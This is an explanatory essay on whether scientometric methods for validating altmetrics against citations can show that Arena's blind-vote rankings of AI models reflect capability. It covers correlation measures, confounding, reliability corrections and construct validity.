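# Whether the test applied to altmetrics and citations can validate user-preference rankings of AI models

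## The four measures and the two questions

Scientometrics is the quantitative study of research. Much of it is about how to tell which papers matter without reading all of them. For decades the main evidence has been the citation count, the number of later publications that refer to a paper. Since about 2010 scientometricians have also gathered quicker signs of interest from the web, such as tweets, news stories and the number of people who save a paper for later. They have tested these signs mostly by checking whether papers that score high on them are also cited often.

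People who build or choose AI models have a similar problem, because there are hundreds of models and no way to observe directly how capable each one is. The traditional solution is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which each model earns a score. A newer one is Arena, a public website that ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Like tweets about papers, these votes come from the public, arrive quickly, and require no expertise. This similarity raises the question of whether the test that scientometricians already have can show that the votes deserve trust.

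Such a test has three parts. The construct is the property someone wants to know about but cannot observe directly, such as research quality or model capability. The proxy is a quicker or cheaper measure that stands in for the construct. The criterion is the better-established measure against which researchers test the proxy. When a scientometrician correlates tweets with citations, tweets are the proxy, citations are the criterion, and research quality is the construct.

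### Citations, attention and readers

Sud and Thelwall's *Evaluating Altmetrics* traces the use of citations to the assumption that scholars who build on an important article will tend to cite it. The main drawback is that citations can take years to appear, because somebody has to read the paper, use its findings in new research and publish that research, and then a database has to index the result. A citation count is therefore of little use for judging last month's papers or a young researcher's record, whereas a mention on social media can appear within hours.

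Altmetrics, which are web-based indicators for papers, exploit this speed. Priem, Taraborelli and colleagues published the field's manifesto, *Altmetrics*, in October 2010. Priem announced it on a mailing list two days later, in *social media metrics of scholarly impact* (2010), and gave two reasons for the project. The new sources were much faster than citations, and they offered a broader picture of impact: "I might save something I don't cite."

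Altmetrics include attention counts and reader counts. An attention count is the number of public mentions or reactions a paper receives, such as tweets, blog posts, news stories or likes. A reader count is the number of users who have saved the paper in a reference manager, a program such as Mendeley that stores papers and formats citations. People can tweet a paper's title without opening the paper, whereas saving it in a reference manager is at least a step towards using it. Reader counts also follow citations more closely than attention counts do.

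The Altmetric Attention Score, the best-known single number in the field, measures attention. Altmetric, the company that computes it, describes it as a weighted count of a paper's mentions. A University of Adelaide library guide, *Attention Score*, lists older default weights of 8 points for a news story, 5 for a blog post and 1 for a tweet. A doctor who shares a paper with other doctors adds more to the score than a journal account that posts the link automatically. Altmetric wrote in a 2017 help page that only the first mention from each source counts.

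Outsiders cannot always reproduce the score from these rules. The Scholarly Kitchen (2021), a blog on scholarly publishing, tried to do so for a short article in the medical journal *JAMA* that had one blog mention and 25 tweets. The weights then in force, 5 for a blog and 0.25 for a tweet, gave a total of about 11, and the older weights gave 30, but the displayed score was 25. Adjustments for who posts may explain some of the gap, but readers cannot check this.

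The score does not include reader counts. Digital Science, Altmetric's parent company, says this is because it cannot show who saved an item, so nobody could audit the figure. The score therefore looks like a summary of altmetrics but leaves out the one closest to citations. Altmetric tells users that it measures attention, not quality, and that people notice papers for many reasons, some of them unflattering.

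### Benchmark scores and blind votes

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. MMLU uses multiple-choice questions, GSM-8K uses mathematics problems, and HumanEval uses programming exercises. The tasks come with an answer key or tests that a computer can run. Anyone can rerun such an evaluation at little cost, and the score is absolute, so a model's 80% does not change when a better model appears.

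*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founding paper of the voting site, classifies evaluations by whether their questions are static or live and whether responses are judged against a known right answer or by human preference. MMLU is static and has right answers, a weekly programming contest is live and has right answers, and Arena is live and uses human preference. The paper criticizes static tests because models may have been trained on the questions, the questions are not open-ended, and many complex tasks have no definitive answer to check against.

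On Arena, a user types any prompt, and the site picks two models, hides their names and shows their answers side by side as A and B. The user may continue the conversation until a winner emerges, and then presses one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the official rankings only if cast while the models were anonymous. In the founding paper, Chiang and colleagues describe a filter that removes conversations in which a model or company name appears. They chose comparisons over marks out of ten because strangers will not share a marking standard but can each say which of two answers is better.

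Arena has since changed the procedure slightly. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models in March 2026, and began counting those votes too on 12 May. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder. The votes also favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, and Arena now corrects for both biases.

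To turn millions of such votes into a ranking, Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each AI model one number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If a and b are equally strong, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as a's strength increases relative to b's. The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena shows some pairs far more often than others, because closely matched models need more votes to separate, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as described in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site. In the same post, LMSYS explained why it was giving up the Elo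 system used in chess. Elo gives recent games more weight because chess players improve or decline, but a fixed version of an AI model doesn't change, so the order of its battles should not matter.

The published scores are the same strengths in other units. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, give the conversion: express strengths on a base-10 scale, multiply by 400 and add 1,000. Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic", since only differences between scores affect the predictions. If A leads B by d points,

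P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With a lead of 100 points, the higher-rated model should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of the votes between the two. The formula also gives predictions for pairs that voters have never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win about 76% of the votes against C.

Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes in its text ranking on 22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the next model, and the top ten were within 26 points of each other. By the formula, a 7-point lead corresponds to 51% of the votes between two models, and a 26-point lead to about 54%. Ranks near the top therefore depend on very small differences in how often users prefer one model to another, so Arena now prints a rank spread beside each rank, showing the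 best and worst rank the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores.

The text ranking is only part of the business. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors across the platform, and annualized revenue of $100 million from evaluation services. AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* dates these figures to June 2026. Before release, AI companies also test unfinished models on the site under codenames to see which version people like.

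Unlike a benchmark score, a Bradley-Terry score is purely relative. Chen and colleagues show how far relative and absolute judgments can diverge, using 1.26 million votes on models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, evidently because voters came to expect more. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change, so a ranking built from wins and losses would not have shown the shift.

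### How to say that two orderings agree

Researchers summarise the agreement between a proxy and a criterion with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (perfect reversal) through 0 (no relation of the kind measured) to 1 (perfect agreement). Three versions are common.

Pearson's coefficient uses the raw values and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It is sensitive to extreme cases. Suppose five invented papers have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 400 citations and, in the same order, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 900 tweets. Pearson's coefficient is above 0.999 because of the fifth paper alone, even though tweets fall as citations rise among the other four.

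Spearman's rho avoids this by replacing each value with its rank and then computing Pearson's coefficient on the ranks. For the five invented papers, rho is exactly 0. Sud and Thelwall note that altmetrics studies normally use Spearman because a few papers collect most of the citations and many have none, which makes the data too lopsided for Pearson's test.

Kendall's tau compares how two measures order every possible pair of objects. A pair is concordant if both measures put the same member ahead and discordant if they disagree. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones, so a tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are concordant and 10% are discordant. Five models form ten pairs, so two rankings that differ only by a swap of two neighbours have a tau of 0.8. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, and at a tau of 0.8 the two measures would order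 about 9,100 of them differently.

Tau and rho values are not directly comparable. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of two neighbours, tau is 0.8 and rho is 0.9. A study that reports rho may therefore seem to have found closer agreement than one that reports tau, even when the rankings agree equally well.

### The chain question and the transfer question

There are two ways to apply the altmetrics test to Arena, and they are easy to confuse because both start from the same studies of papers.

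The chain question is whether a correlation between attention and citations among papers, combined with a correlation between attention and votes among AI models, gives any reason to trust the votes. For example, an analyst might count the posts and news stories about each AI model and find that the most discussed models also sit near the top of Arena. The analyst might then argue that this supports the ranking, because scientometricians have already tested attention against citations. Even if both correlations were high, the argument would still have to assume that attention reflects an AI model's quality in the way it reflects a paper's.

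The transfer question keeps only the design of the test and leaves out attention. The test becomes a single correlation across AI models, with votes in place of tweets and benchmark scores in place of citations.

| Part of the test | Altmetrics studies | Transferred to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Objects compared | Papers | AI models |
| Construct | Research quality | Model capability |
| Proxy | Attention count or reader count | Preference ranking from votes |
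| Criterion | Citation count | Benchmark score |

Researchers have correlated user votes with benchmark scores, and scientometricians have studied for more than a decade what correlations between altmetrics and citations mean, but no study seems to have connected the two literatures. Any lesson about AI models drawn from research on papers is therefore an inference, and it holds only as far as the two columns of the table are alike.

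The two cases differ in at least two ways. Chiang and colleagues' scheme places Arena and a benchmark such as MMLU at opposite corners because they use different questions and judge answers differently. If their rankings disagree, users may be asking for things the benchmark leaves out, or misjudging answers the benchmark would mark correctly, and the correlation coefficient alone cannot distinguish these causes. What the votes are meant to measure is also less settled than the table suggests. In a presentation of the platform, Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The votes measure satisfaction fairly directly, but when they are read as a ranking of capability, they are a proxy that needs to be checked against a criterion.

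## What a correlation with an established measure can prove

Suppose a scientometrician finds that papers with many tweets also have many citations, and concludes that tweet counts reflect research quality. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The criterion reflects the construct: papers with more citations tend to be better research.
2. The proxy correlates with the criterion: papers with more tweets tend to have more citations.
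3. The correlation arises because both reflect the construct: people tweet good research and also cite it.
4. So the proxy reflects the construct: papers with more tweets tend to be better research.

The correlation coefficient tests only the second premise. Altmetrics researchers mostly assume the first. According to *Using altmetrics for detecting impactful research in quasi-zero-day time-windows*, the rationale is that people accept citations because they have been used for so long. Sud and Thelwall would prefer to test altmetrics against rankings by expert reviewers, but few experts will rank long lists of papers, so researchers use citations instead.

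Researchers examine the third premise even less. Sud and Thelwall write that, in practice, researchers accept a positive and statistically significant correlation as evidence if the comparison has no obvious source of bias. This standard is weak because most of the ways the argument can fail involve this premise. The same problem arises when researchers compare votes with benchmark scores instead of tweets with citations. The argument then assumes that votes and benchmark scores agree because both reflect the same capability.

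### Where a correlation can come from

Sud and Thelwall draw a diagram with arrows for everything that could connect altmetrics with citations. Research quality may influence both counts, and so may biases such as the authors' nationality or the paper's language. Other biases affect only one count. For example, an amusing title may attract tweets, and review articles may attract citations. Each count may also influence the other, and chance affects both. They then remove most of the arrows and put them back step by step.

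If only separate biases and chance affected tweet and citation counts, the two should be uncorrelated. An amusing title, for example, adds tweets without adding citations. A bias that affects only one count in this way can weaken a correlation but cannot create one.

Next, Sud and Thelwall restore the causal arrows between the counts, which gives the case they find most worrying. Some researchers discover a paper on Twitter and later cite it, and some readers discover a paper through a citation and then tweet it. The counts now correlate positively even though quality influences neither.

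It is more realistic to suppose that quality influences citations but not tweets. Tweets could then reflect quality only indirectly, when people tweet papers because others have cited them. This effect of citations on tweets is probably the weakest in the diagram, since most tweets appear long before the first citation. Researchers have also tested by experiment whether tweets increase citations. If they do, this would raise the correlation without making tweets a better sign of quality. On Arena, the effect of citations on tweets corresponds to an effect of benchmark scores on votes, which should be weak because voters who cannot see a model's name are unlikely to be influenced by its published results.

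With all the arrows in place, the coefficient mixes everything together, and a little arithmetic shows how badly it can mislead. Express every quantity in standard units, and suppose there is one common cause, a third factor that moves both proxy and criterion and is unrelated to quality. Quality moves the proxy with strength a and the criterion with strength c. The common cause moves them with strengths b and d. If everything else is independent noise, then

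correlation = ac + bd

The strengths in this table are invented.

| Case | Quality → proxy (a) | Quality → criterion (c) | Common cause → proxy (b) | Common cause → criterion (d) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality moves both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Quality moves neither | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Quality moves only the criterion | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| The common cause pushes in opposite directions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

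A researcher who sees only the last column cannot tell the first three cases apart. In the third case, the argument's first two premises are true, since the criterion reflects quality and the proxy correlates with the criterion, but its conclusion is false because the proxy has nothing to do with quality.

In the bottom row, quality influences both measures, but the correlation is still zero. *Do Altmetrics Work?* (Thelwall, Haustein and colleagues, 2013) found something similar when it compared tweets with citations for 135,331 biomedical articles that had at least one tweet. The correlation was −0.19, so articles with more tweets tended to have fewer citations. The likely reason is that Twitter was growing fast, so newer articles attracted more tweets but had had less time to attract citations.

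To get around this, Thelwall and colleagues devised a sign test, which compares each article with the ones published just before and just after it in the same journal. An article counts as a success if it has more tweets and more citations than the average of its two neighbours, or fewer of both, and as a failure if it has more of one and fewer of the other. There were 24,315 successes (57%) and 18,576 failures (43%), which is far from what chance would produce.

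So there was a positive link between tweets and citations, at least among neighbouring articles. But the sign test doesn't measure how strong the link is, and it removes only the effect of time, so an author's fame could still attract both tweets and citations. Thelwall and colleagues also tried a more conventional correction, adjusting the correlation statistically for publication order. The result was 0.009, which is positive but too small to be useful.

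Time probably has the opposite effect among AI models. Newer models tend to do better both with users and on benchmarks, so a sample covering several years could show a high correlation even if the improvements users prefer differ from those that raise benchmark scores. This is an inference from the studies of papers, but it suggests that comparing models of about the same age, the remedy used for papers, would be worthwhile.

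### Evidence from the people behind the counts

To defend the third premise, Sud and Thelwall want evidence that quality is at least one reason people mention a paper, and that the common biases are small by comparison. They suggest three further kinds of study.

The most direct way to evaluate an indicator is to interview the people who create the data. Tweet counts look better as an indicator if tweeters mostly say that they share papers they find useful for research, and worse if many say that they share funny titles. The answers can be surprising, as in one earlier set of interviews, where some academics had tweeted about articles after reading only a blog post about them. But interviews take time and reach few people, who may have forgotten their reasons or prefer to hide them.

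Content analysis avoids some of this. Coders take a random sample of posts, classify the apparent motive behind each one, and report how often they agree. They can cover more posts than interviewers can cover people, and they don't rely on anyone's memory. However, tweets are often too short to reveal a motive, and clever spam may fool the coders. With both methods, research-related motives should be the most common, and the other motives must not systematically favour particular kinds of paper.

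Pragmatic tests check whether a measure helps someone do a job. Researchers might ask people to find useful papers with and without altmetrics, then compare how long they take and how satisfied they are. Sud and Thelwall warn that people may like altmetrics for leading them to entertaining but irrelevant papers, so researchers have to ask whether the altmetrics helped with the original task. This problem is harder to avoid on Arena, where a vote is itself a report of satisfaction.

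Sud and Thelwall treat correlation as a screening test. Because it takes little effort, they recommend running it in many fields first to find out where an altmetric might work, then following up the promising fields with content analysis, interviews and finally pragmatic tests. The result applies only to the setting tested. They note that even citations can be valid for comparing papers within a field but invalid for comparing medicine with sociology, because citation habits differ between the two.

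### How large a correlation to expect

Even if the third premise holds, we still need to know how high a correlation must be before anyone should rely on the proxy. Statistical significance is little help, because almost any correlation is significant in a large sample. Thelwall and colleagues found a significant correlation of 0.05 between Facebook posts and citations in a sample of 24,822 articles. Behavioural scientists often use the psychologist Jacob Cohen's labels instead, in which 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

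Thelwall (2016), in *Interpreting correlations between citation counts and other indicators*, used simulated papers to test whether such labels make sense for citation data. Each data set had 400 papers, 100 at each of four quality levels. The simulation drew two counts for each paper, one for citations and one for an alternative indicator, and these were related only through the paper's quality. The counts came from a lognormal distribution converted to whole numbers, which, like real citation data, has many low values and a few very high ones.

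Thelwall varied three settings. The location parameter μ, which had 40 values from 0.1 to 4, controls how high the counts typically are. The scale parameter σ, set to 0.5, 1 or 2, controls how widely they spread. The quality multiplier q, which had 11 values from 1 to 2, controls how strongly quality affects the counts, because the four quality levels have location parameters of

μ, μq, μq², μq³

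At q = 1 quality has no effect, and at q = 2 the location parameter doubles with each level. The settings combine into 40 × 3 × 11 = 1,320 sets. Thelwall ran each one 1,000 times and averaged the Spearman correlations.

The average correlation was only 0.2 with the strongest quality effect (q = 2), the smallest spread and the lowest counts. The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(μ + σ²/2), which gives a mean count of about 1.3 for the lowest quality level and about 2.5 for the highest, on a scale where an uncited paper scores 1. When counts were high, the correlation rose to 0.9 or more unless the quality effect was quite small. Thelwall attributes the difference to ties. If most papers have a count of 1 or 2, many papers of different quality have the same count, and ranking by count cannot separate them.

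Part of the contrast arises because q multiplies the location parameter, so the quality levels also move further apart as μ rises. With q = 2, they run from 0.1 to 0.8 at μ = 0.1 and from 1 to 8 at μ = 1. Ties lose information about papers with few citations, but the difference between 0.2 and 0.9 overstates the effect of ties alone.

Thelwall concludes that scientometrics can have no universal thresholds for a weak or strong correlation. A field with more citations per paper should show higher correlations even if altmetrics are no better linked to quality there, and a uniform set of papers, such as those from a single journal, should show lower ones. Researchers should therefore report the average and variance of their counts with the coefficient, and compare fields only when their averages and variances are similar.

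In principle, researchers could also divide the observed correlation by the one a simulation gives for a perfect relationship, to see how close it comes to the maximum. But this requires knowing how strongly quality drives citations, which nobody knows. The simulation also assumes that only quality connects the two counts. That is rarely true, since some people save a paper in Mendeley because they intend to cite it. Thelwall suggests reporting a range of corrected values under different assumptions, and doubts that researchers will often be able to interpret a coefficient's strength realistically.

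Thelwall limits these results to whole-number counts, so the figures do not carry over to Bradley-Terry scores or benchmark percentages. The underlying problem does carry over, because imprecise measures of any kind correlate less than the things they measure. The usual way to allow for this is through reliability, which is how far a measure agrees with itself when someone repeats it with other voters, items or dates. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* defines it as the proportion of the variance in the scores that is not due to measurement error, and gives a correction that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Written as a prediction of what a researcher will observe, it is

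observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of criterion)

Suppose model capability as voters see it and capability as a benchmark tests it have a true correlation of 0.8. If the votes have a reliability of 0.6 and the benchmark 0.7, the observed correlation would be 0.8 times the square root of the product of the reliabilities (about 0.65), or about 0.52. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only about 0.65. An analyst who saw 0.52 and concluded that the votes and the benchmark measured rather different things would be mistaking noise in the measures for a difference in what they measure.

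The correction can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating agreement when an analyst underestimates reliability. An observed correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.93 if the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, but only 0.67 if both are 0.9. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, and it was derived for Pearson's coefficient, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations. Above all, it corrects only for random error, not for bias. If a common cause produced the whole correlation, the correction makes that spurious correlation larger.

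### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists faced the same problems decades earlier with tests of personality and intelligence. Campbell and Fiske argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) that a single correlation is never enough to validate a test. Researchers need convergent evidence that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant evidence that measures of different traits agree less. A test can therefore fail because it correlates too highly with a measure of a different trait.

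Every score depends partly on the trait being measured and partly on the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed Kelley and Krey's 1934 study of schoolchildren, which measured traits through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The ratings seem to have mainly captured a general impression of each child.

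To separate trait from method, researchers must measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in a matrix. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for judging the matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. They should also correlate more highly than measures that share neither trait nor method, and ideally more highly than measures of different traits by the same method. The pattern of relationships among the traits should be similar whichever method is used.

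A test of social intelligence shows why the comparisons matter. In data that R. L. Thorndike published in 1936, three of its subtests correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31. When Campbell and Fiske paired social-intelligence subtests with mental-alertness subtests of a different type, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.40, so the social-intelligence subtests had more in common with a test of mental alertness than with each other. Without that comparison, the first set of correlations could be mistaken for modest support for the test.

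A correlation between tweets and citations fills one cell of a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with one trait and two methods. Campbell and Fiske found that such isolated coefficients were common in their own field and warned that they tend to hide how much the method contributes. A single correlation between votes and benchmark scores has the same weakness. But a stranger's vote and an answer key are very different methods, and Campbell and Fiske count agreement between two clearly distinct methods as sufficient convergent evidence. They consider discriminant evidence never complete, because researchers can only show that a test differs from the particular traits they included.

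If two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske see three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third is a serious possibility for AI models, because "capability" may cover several abilities that do not vary together. Votes and a benchmark could then both be valid and still disagree.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), for example, argues that if mathematics benchmarks such as MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the rest ranked the models.

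The capability benchmarks converged well but discriminated poorly. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with those on other reasoning benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted agreement between pairs of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. When they distinguished multiple-choice questions, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a language model, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. One benchmark, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did.

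Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on almost everything and so explain much of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge. Even so, a preference ranking that correlates highly with a reasoning benchmark will probably also correlate highly with a knowledge benchmark, and the analyst cannot tell which of the two the voters were responding to.

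### Validity as cause and effect

Some psychologists think this focus on correlations is misplaced. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Validation research should then study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

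For example, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. But shoe size does not measure vocabulary, because learning new words does not make a child's feet grow. A higher correlation or a larger sample would not change this.

The objection applies directly to the third premise, a causal claim that researchers usually defend with a correlation. It also raises a problem for the first condition, because it is not obvious that either "research quality" or "model capability" exists as a single attribute. Sud and Thelwall refer to pure research quality only on the assumption that it exists. To test the causal claim for votes, researchers would make an answer more correct while keeping its length, tone and layout the same, and see whether it wins more often.

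But the causal definition is also incomplete, because as Borsboom and colleagues word it, any effect of the attribute on the scores is enough, however small. If research quality had a slight effect on tweets and funny titles had an enormous one, tweet counts would satisfy the definition and still be useless for ranking papers. Anyone using a proxy needs to know how much of its variation comes from the construct, and correlations, suitably corrected and compared, are still the main evidence on that. They cannot establish that the construct affects the proxy, but once other evidence has, they help show whether the effect is large enough for the proxy to be useful.

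### Conditions for relying on a proxy

Taken together, these arguments give six conditions for using a proxy in place of a construct:

- **Sound criterion.** There is evidence that the criterion reflects the construct, and that evidence does not come from its correlation with the proxy.
- **Reliability.** The proxy gives much the same ordering with other voters, items or dates, and researchers judge its correlation with the criterion against the maximum that the two reliabilities allow.
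- **No rival explanation.** The correlation survives when researchers hold likely common causes constant, and it does not arise because one measure influences the other.
- **Discrimination.** The proxy agrees more closely with other measures of the same construct than with measures of different ones.
- **A causal link.** Experiments, or studies of the people who produce the data, show that changes in the construct change the proxy.
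- **The same setting.** The evidence comes from the kind of objects, and the range of quality, for which people intend to use the proxy.

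## How closely attention and reader counts follow citations

Scientometricians have run the screening test hundreds of times and found a fairly steady pattern. Reader counts correlate moderately to strongly with citations, and attention counts correlate weakly. Published correlations between altmetrics and citations range from −0.48 to 0.95, but much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers counted and how they combined the results.

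### The pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The largest one on this subject appeared in 2024 and covers 914 correlations from 111 studies of 13 indicators. Many of these correlations are not independent, since a single study may report dozens of them, one for each field or year, all from the same database. A plain average would treat them as separate pieces of evidence, so the analysis uses a multi-level model. It first converts each correlation r to a quantity called Fisher's z, which has no ceiling at 1:

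z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

It then treats each result as a sum of four parts:

z = overall average + deviation of the study + deviation of the sample within the study + sampling error

The pooled correlation is the overall average converted back to r. For Mendeley readers it is 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.58. Usage (views and downloads) is next at 0.45, followed by Twitter at 0.36, with a wide interval of 0.19 to 0.50. The correlation for the Altmetric Attention Score is only 0.18, and its interval includes zero. Blogs, news stories and Facebook posts correlate weakly with citations, and the analysis could not distinguish the correlations for Wikipedia and Reddit mentions from zero.

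The narrow interval for Mendeley shows how precisely we know the average correlation, not how much the correlation varies between studies. About 61% of the variation in the Mendeley results lies between studies and 38% between samples within the same study. Sampling error explains almost none of it, so the true correlation differs from one set of papers to another.

The meta-analysis tested whether publication year, field, citation database, the time allowed for citations, or the exclusion of papers with zero counts might explain such differences. For Mendeley and usage, none of these had a detectable effect. For Twitter only the citation database mattered, and for the Attention Score only the field. Its conclusion is that the links are structural and persist across fields and years. That may be right, but the test was not very sensitive, because it sorted papers into six broad fields and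 many studies had not reported when they collected their data.

The correlation between Mendeley reader counts and citations varies across narrower fields. Thelwall (2017), in *Are Mendeley Reader Counts Useful Impact Indicators in all Fields?*, measured it separately in 325 fields, using 1,257,148 articles from 2012. It was positive in every field and averaged 0.67, but ranged from 0.255 to 0.829. The average is probably higher than the pooled 0.54 because each correlation covers a single field and year, and the articles had five years to collect citations.

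Thelwall traced most of the low values to technical faults. Algebra, geometry and classics had so few readers per article that tied counts hid the relationship. In signal processing, the citation database had indexed one conference twice and apparently split its citations between the copies, which left one paper with 141 readers and no citations. In two other categories, the low values were genuine because the people who saved papers were not the people who cited them. In one immunology and microbiology category, 48% of first authors were in China but only 1% of readers were, because few Chinese researchers use Mendeley. In the drug guides category, 22% of readers were master's students, who may use a paper in class and never publish anything that cites it.

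### Why the meta-analyses disagree about Twitter

Two earlier meta-analyses found much lower correlations for Twitter. *Alternative metrics in scientometrics* (Bornmann, 2015) pooled the first few years of research. *Altmetrics: an analysis of the state-of-the-art* (Erdt, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2016) used 25 studies and included only Spearman correlations.

| Indicator | Bornmann | Erdt and colleagues | 2024 meta-analysis |
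|---|---|---|---|
| Mendeley readers | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Twitter | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Blogs | 0.12 | 0.12 | weak |

Bornmann's figure for Twitter is an average of nine correlation coefficients, weighted by the number of papers behind each. The coefficient that Thelwall and colleagues found for biomedical articles, −0.19, has 39% of the total weight. Twitter's growth largely explains that negative value, and the other eight coefficients average about 0.13. Erdt and colleagues got a similar figure, 0.11, using a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies and so stops one huge sample from dominating.

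The 0.36 from the 2024 analysis may be higher because of where its studies got their citation counts. Studies that used Web of Science, a selective database of journals, found correlations about 0.24 lower than studies that used sources such as Google Scholar, Dimensions or PubMed. When a model includes the citation source as a variable, its headline estimate normally describes the comparison group, so the 0.36 probably applies to studies that used the other sources. If so, subtracting the Web of Science effect on the z scale gives about 0.13 for studies that used Web of Science. This is an inference from the published coefficients, but it would reconcile all three meta-analyses, because the earlier two relied mainly on Web of Science for their Twitter results. A suggested explanation in the 2024 analysis is that broader databases include more applied research, which is closer to what Twitter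 users care about.

The Mendeley figures differ less, and how studies treat papers with no readers may explain part of the gap. Erdt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 in ordinary data sets and 0.547 in those limited to papers with at least one reader, but the two figures came from different studies. When Thelwall removed articles without a Mendeley record from a single large sample, the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.66.

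### Attention to half a million papers

Costas, Zahedi and Wouters (2014), in *Do 'altmetrics' correlate with citations?*, avoided the problems of pooling by using one large sample of papers of similar age. They counted citations up to the end of 2012 for 500,229 papers from the second half of 2011. The correlation with citations was 0.167 for Twitter, 0.126 for blogs, 0.099 for Facebook, 0.076 for news and 0.184 for the sum of all mentions.

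For comparison, the average number of citations that papers in the same journal had received in earlier years correlated with a new paper's citations at 0.478. This journal average was therefore a much better guide to how papers ranked by citations than a count of all the tweets, posts and news stories about them.

Yet the relationship looks strong in group averages from the same data. Papers with no mentions averaged 1.28 citations, and those with five or more mentions averaged 7.85. Both results are correct. About 85% of the papers had no mentions, so mention counts could not separate the good papers in that group from the bad ones, and the group included more than half of the most cited 1%.

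Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, found the same combination in 20.9 million papers from 2012 to 2019. News outlets covered 3.3% of the papers, and Twitter users mentioned 27.5%. Papers in the most cited tenth appeared in the news at 3.8 times the overall rate, or about 12.5% of the time, so roughly seven out of eight had no news coverage. The correlation between being in the top tenth and appearing in the news, each coded as yes or no, is only about 0.17.

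Prestige may explain part of even this weak relationship. The 50 top-ranked universities produced 21% of the papers but received 31% of the citations and 43% of the news coverage. Yang and colleagues found that a university's rank still predicted coverage after they adjusted for a paper's citations and novelty. A famous university can attract both journalists and citing authors to a paper, whatever the paper's quality.

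### Why reader counts do better

Readers and citers are largely the same people. *Mapping the impact of papers on various status groups* (Bornmann, Mutz and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which about 85% of Mendeley users said they saved papers in order to cite them. A paper's reader count rises when a researcher saves it, but its citation count rises only when that researcher publishes an article citing it. *National Research Impact Indicators from Mendeley Readers* (Thelwall and Fairclough, 2015) estimates this delay at about a year.

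This lead makes reader counts useful for forecasting. *Are Mendeley reader counts high enough for research evaluations* covers 104,520 articles in the month they first appeared in the citation database Scopus. They averaged between 0.1 and 0.8 readers each, depending on the field, and had about ten times as many readers as citations. Thelwall (2018) then compared reader counts from the first month with citations after 20 months. The correlation was moderate or strong in eight of ten fields, and the two exceptions had samples of only 18 and 36 articles. Early reader counts predicted later citations better than early citation counts did.

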